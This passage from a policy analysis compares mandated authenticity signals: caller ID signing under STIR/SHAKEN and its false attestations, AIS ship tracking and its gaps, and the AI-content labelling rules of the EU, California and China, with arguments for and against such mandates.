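Much of the gap comes from old equipment. The signature travels in a part of the set-up message that only internet-based networks carry, so it disappears if the call crosses an older network, even when the companies at both ends have done what the law requires. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* calls this a leading cause of unsigned calls. The industry groups INCOMPAS and CCA (2025) also blamed older networks in the middle of the path, as did many other respondents to the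 FCC's 2025 review, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

As with news pictures, losses build up along the path. If a call passes through three networks and each has an 80% chance of being modern (an invented figure), there is only a 51% chance that all three are.

The law accounts for part of the gap. According to the FCC (2025), companies have no duty to sign if their networks are entirely old, if they cannot obtain the necessary credentials, or if they resell service over other companies' equipment. A company with older equipment must only take "reasonable measures" towards a solution. In 2025 the FCC proposed to give such companies two years to upgrade or adopt a substitute.

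Small carriers are furthest behind in signing calls. TNS, which sells call analysis to phone companies, found that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025. The figure was 17.5% between smaller carriers, according to *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*, BriefGlance's summary of the same TNS report. The mandate has therefore worked well among companies that could afford new networks and much less well among the rest.

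### What an A is worth

The next table uses TransNexus's figures for August 2026. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Grade | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls with this grade | Robocalls per 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |

The grade is useful on average, since a call with a C is about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A. But so many calls have an A that about four in ten of the graded robocalls have one too. (The three shares add up to 47.5%, less than the 54.8% of calls that arrived signed. TransNexus does not explain the difference.)

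The grade does not identify the worst companies. TransNexus ranked the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed, and 71% of those companies' calls had an A, the same share as among all graded calls.

Some of these grades are correct. A telemarketer or fraudster who rents a number has a right to use it, and the signature doesn't cover the caller's intentions, so the phone company can honestly give an A to an unwanted call.

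Some caller ID attestations are false. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or B attestation. An A on such a call must be wrong because it vouches for the caller's right to use the number, but a B may be accurate because it makes no such claim. According to TNS, some of the largest carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025, and smaller carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

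In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls that used a false number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's assurance about the numbers. The FCC thinks that vague rules explain many wrong grades, and that some companies exploit them. It also says that some errors are honest, because a company that sells service through resellers may never learn who the caller is.

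Fraudsters have more to gain from an A grade now that phone companies use the grades to filter calls. Numeracle told the FCC in October 2025 that 93.4% of robocalls from the most prolific signers had an A. That suggests bad callers have moved to wherever an A is easiest to get. However, the available percentages come from companies that count in different ways and sell remedies, so they do not show how quickly false grades have spread.

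Signing still helps after a call is made, because it records which company let the call in. INCOMPAS and CCA argue that the FCC should judge the system partly by this benefit. ZipDX, a conference-call company that campaigns against robocalls, found that just 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed.

The FCC's May 2026 proposal would require every company to investigate the companies it accepts calls from. It would also specify what each grade requires and ban companies from accepting unsigned calls over internet connections. Unsigned calls usually go through now.

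### Ships that do not broadcast

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) does for ships roughly what radios were meant to do for cars. A transponder broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed, and nearby ships, coastal stations and satellites pick up the message.

SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, requires an AIS transponder on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) that make international voyages, on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage that do not, and on passenger ships of any size. Governments had to phase this in by the end of 2004. The convention lets each government decide how far the rule applies to fishing vessels. The European Union, for example, requires AIS on its fishing vessels longer than 15 metres.

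Researchers can count ships that don't broadcast their positions, because radar satellites detect a hull whether or not its transponder is on. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, a 2024 study in *Nature*, compared satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with ships' broadcast positions. Public tracking systems missed 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels, and 21% to 30% of the activity of transport and energy vessels. The images covered about 15% of the ocean's surface, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place, according to ICSF, a group that supports fishing workers.

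These figures measure absence from public tracking, not lawbreaking. ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* notes that the law does not require every boat to broadcast. Faunalytics' *Most Fishing Vessels Operate Hidden From Public Knowledge* adds that crews sometimes switch the transponder off, satellites receive signals poorly in some regions, and some governments restrict the data from their coastal stations. Many fishing vessels also report to their own government through a separate system whose data are not public. A ship a few kilometres away may still receive a signal that satellites miss, so AIS probably works better for preventing collisions than these percentages suggest.

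The contrast between merchant and fishing vessels suggests that the legal duty matters. International rules cover most large merchant ships, and roughly three-quarters of transport and energy activity appears in public tracking. The rules leave fishing vessels to national governments, and about one in four appears. Motives also differ, since a fishing crew may want to hide a good fishing ground from competitors or an illegal catch from inspectors. But a duty that does not cover the vessels with the strongest reasons to hide will always leave a similar gap.

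### Wrong positions at sea

AIS messages have no signatures, so a receiver cannot check who sent them. In 2021, analysts at SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, two organisations that monitor the oceans by satellite, reported AIS tracks that placed about 100 warships where they had not been, sometimes close to a rival's waters.

Some crews also broadcast a false position for their own ship, for example to hide a call at a port under sanctions. When only nearby ships received AIS messages, a false position mainly endangered the ship that sent it. Insurers, banks and sanctions officials now use the tracks as evidence of where a ship has been, so a false track can be worth as much as the ship's cargo.

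Many of the wrong positions that ships broadcast are honest errors. Military jamming can disrupt the satellite signals that ships use to find their position, and their transponders then broadcast the wrong location. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward counted nearly 1,000 affected ships a day in and around the Gulf. Requiring signed messages would have helped against the invented warship tracks, but these wrong positions would still have had valid signatures.

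### Three laws for AI-made content

Rules for AI-made pictures, sound and video are much newer. The table sets out the main duties in the European Union, California and China.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | AI Act, Article 50 | AI Transparency Act, as amended in October 2025 | Measures for labelling AI-generated content, March 2025 |
| Makers bound | Providers of generating systems on the EU market | Providers of systems with more than a million monthly users | Online services that offer generation to the public |
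| What they must add | Machine-readable mark on sound, pictures, video and text | Hidden record in pictures, video and sound, plus an optional visible one | Hidden record, plus a visible label where the public could be misled |
| Platforms | No duty under Article 50 to keep or show marks | Must find, show and not knowingly remove provenance records | Must check files and add a notice |
| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 for makers, 1 January 2027 for platforms | 1 September 2025 |
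| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Set by other laws |

### Europe binds the makers

Shortly before the duty to mark AI output began, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers that already had a generator on the market four extra months to adapt. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that a generator launched on 3 August 2026 had to mark its output from the first day, while an older one had until 2 December. The second deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to measure compliance. Before the duty began, Rijsbosch and colleagues found a machine-readable mark in only 19 of 50 generators.

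Organisations that use AI in their work have a separate duty to tell people when they publish a deepfake or AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. This exception spares newspapers from labelling every article that an AI tool helped to write, but it relies on the publisher's own account of the review.

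The law requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it does not specify a technique. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details by requiring signatories to add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that both are needed because no single technique is enough to meet the legal requirement. Fingerprinting is optional.

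About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). The signatories to its section on marking include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The published list does not include xAI, Midjourney or Stability AI, which all offer image generators. These three companies have the same legal duty as the signatories but must show compliance by other means.

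The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* says that signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while authorities will assess other companies' methods one by one. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* points out that those authorities may disagree with one another. Signatories could still lose a dispute, because the regulation of July 2026 describes the code's legal effect as limited and says that it gives no presumption of conformity.

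Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, fall partly outside Article 50 of the AI Act, which applies to AI systems and not to models, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. A company that builds an app on a downloaded model must mark the app's pictures, even if the app is free and open-source, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to Article 50. A company that publishes only the model has no such duty. Somebody who runs that model at home for private purposes is not a "deployer" under the Act and has no duty to disclose deepfakes, so neither the company nor the user has to mark the pictures.

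### California adds the platforms

California's law addresses a weakness in Europe's approach, which is that a mark does little good if a platform removes it. From January 2027, social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must check whether a file contains a provenance record that follows a widely adopted standard. They must tell users when the record reliably shows that AI made the file or that a camera captured it, and let users inspect the record. They must not knowingly remove such a record where keeping it is technically feasible. Instagram labelled 14% of AI-made posts in Indicator's March 2026 test, which suggests that platforms would have to change a lot.

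Makers of large generators must offer a free tool that detects the generators' output, and must embed in that output a hidden record that is very hard to remove. If they license a system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the system's ability to add the record. The contract requirement matters because many apps built on marked models have produced unmarked pictures. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must offer signing, switched on by default.

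The law also covers open models indirectly. From 2027, websites that host generating systems for download must not knowingly offer one that lacks the required disclosures. This puts the duty on a few large sites instead of millions of users. The rule does not affect copies that people already have, and anyone with the files can modify the system. The makers' duties do not apply to generators with fewer than a million monthly users, and the law does not cover text.

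### China covers the whole chain

Four Chinese agencies issued the labelling measures together with a compulsory national standard, which specifies where the hidden record goes and what it contains. The record must name the service that made the content and give the file an identifying number. A platform that finds the record must tell viewers the content is AI-made.

The measures also cover files without a record. If the uploader declares that such a file is AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If the uploader declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires notices to reflect the strength of the evidence in this way.

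App stores must ask whether the apps they list generate content and check the labelling of those that do. The measures also forbid anyone to delete, forge or hide labels maliciously, or to supply tools for doing so. A user can ask a service for a file without a visible label, but the service must explain the user's responsibilities and keep a log for at least six months.

These rules leave fewer gaps than the other two, partly because Chinese platforms already check their users' identities. The log of people who asked for unlabelled files can help to trace satirists as well as fraudsters. The measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to existing laws. They do not apply to companies and researchers that develop AI without offering it to the public. The ban on tampering with labels covers everyone, but the rules are hard to enforce against a person who runs an open model at home.

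### What full compliance would change for a viewer

In the earlier example, 200 of the feed's 1,000 pictures were AI-made and 30% of those were labelled, so an unlabelled picture had a 15% chance of being AI-made. If a law bound the makers of 80% of the AI-made pictures (an invented figure) and all of them complied, that chance would depend on how many of the marks platforms showed. If platforms showed only half, 80 of the AI-made pictures would be labelled and 120 would not, and an unlabelled picture would still have a 13% chance of being AI-made. If platforms showed every mark, only 40 AI-made pictures would be unlabelled and the chance would fall to 5%.

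Most of the improvement in this example comes from the platforms, so a law that binds only the makers may make little noticeable difference to viewers. The 5% is also an average. People who want to deceive will choose tools that add no mark, so a shocking unlabelled picture of a minister is more likely to be fake than a random unlabelled picture of a beach. Viewers who are used to labels may trust the picture of the minister more, as the experiments on partial labelling suggest.

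### For and against compulsion

The strongest reason for a mandate is that a company that marks its AI-generated pictures alone may lose customers, who often prefer unmarked ones, to a competitor that does not. A mandate removes that disadvantage, at least among the companies it binds. Caller ID supports this, since carriers missed the deadline for signing calls voluntarily, and large carriers signed most of their traffic once the law required it.

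A mandate also creates legal consequences for false signals. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million over the Biden calls, and the FCC could pursue the company partly because the rules made it responsible for the grades it gave. Under a purely voluntary scheme, a signer that made a false claim might lose only its certificate.

Critics can point to the same records, which show that after five years nearly half of the calls TransNexus measures still arrive unsigned, and that a large share of the calls that grading was meant to expose carry the highest grade. TNS (2026) found that fraudsters still get calls through with high grades. Numeracle concludes that "implicit trust in carrier self-attestation has failed". On this view, the mandates got carriers to sign calls faster than they got them to check callers honestly, and the signatures then gave bad callers some credibility.

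This is a good argument for checking the signers, which the FCC now proposes, but a weaker one against the mandate. Without signatures, the fraudulent calls would still happen, and there would be less evidence of where they came from. The argument is stronger for pictures, because viewers see the label themselves. A phone company can learn that an A from a particular carrier means little and adjust its filter, but few viewers will keep track of which labels to trust across hundreds of image generators.

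Mandates can also hurt honest people whose situations don't fit the rules well. Convo, which provides video interpreting for calls by deaf people, told the FCC that its users' calls may get a C rating. Other companies might then block those calls or mark them as spam. That risk grows as more honest calls get an A rating. Small carriers face a similar problem, because replacing a rural network costs far more per customer than replacing one in a city.

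### Writing a standard into law

A law that names a specific technique can stay in force after the technique is abandoned. The proposed American rule requiring radios that let cars exchange messages relied on a technology that lost its frequencies a few years later. On NHTSA's timetable, carmakers would have put the radios into about 12 million new cars in 2022, after the FCC had told transport users to switch to another technology.

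Caller ID signing has a milder form of the same problem. The FCC required companies to follow the versions of the standards that were current when their duty began, which for the first companies means March 2020. The industry body ATIS has since revised those standards, so a company can meet its legal minimum with an outdated version. In May 2026 the FCC asked whether it should require the latest one. In a related debate about older networks, ATIS warned that "[s]tandards are not a proxy for regulations" and that a regulator should study whether a standard is suitable before making it compulsory.

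The European approach is more flexible because the Act states the required result and leaves the technique to the code, which is easier to revise. Officials are doing something similar for crawler opt-outs by keeping the list of accepted signals outside the law. But this flexibility may not last. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) observes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata, although the code does not name it. C2PA could therefore become the standard in practice while researchers are still reporting flaws in its design.

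Leaving the technique entirely open also causes confusion, as the mismatch between OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's labels shows. China's single compulsory format avoids this, but a flaw in it would affect every service at once, and the services could not switch to a better format until the government changed the standard.
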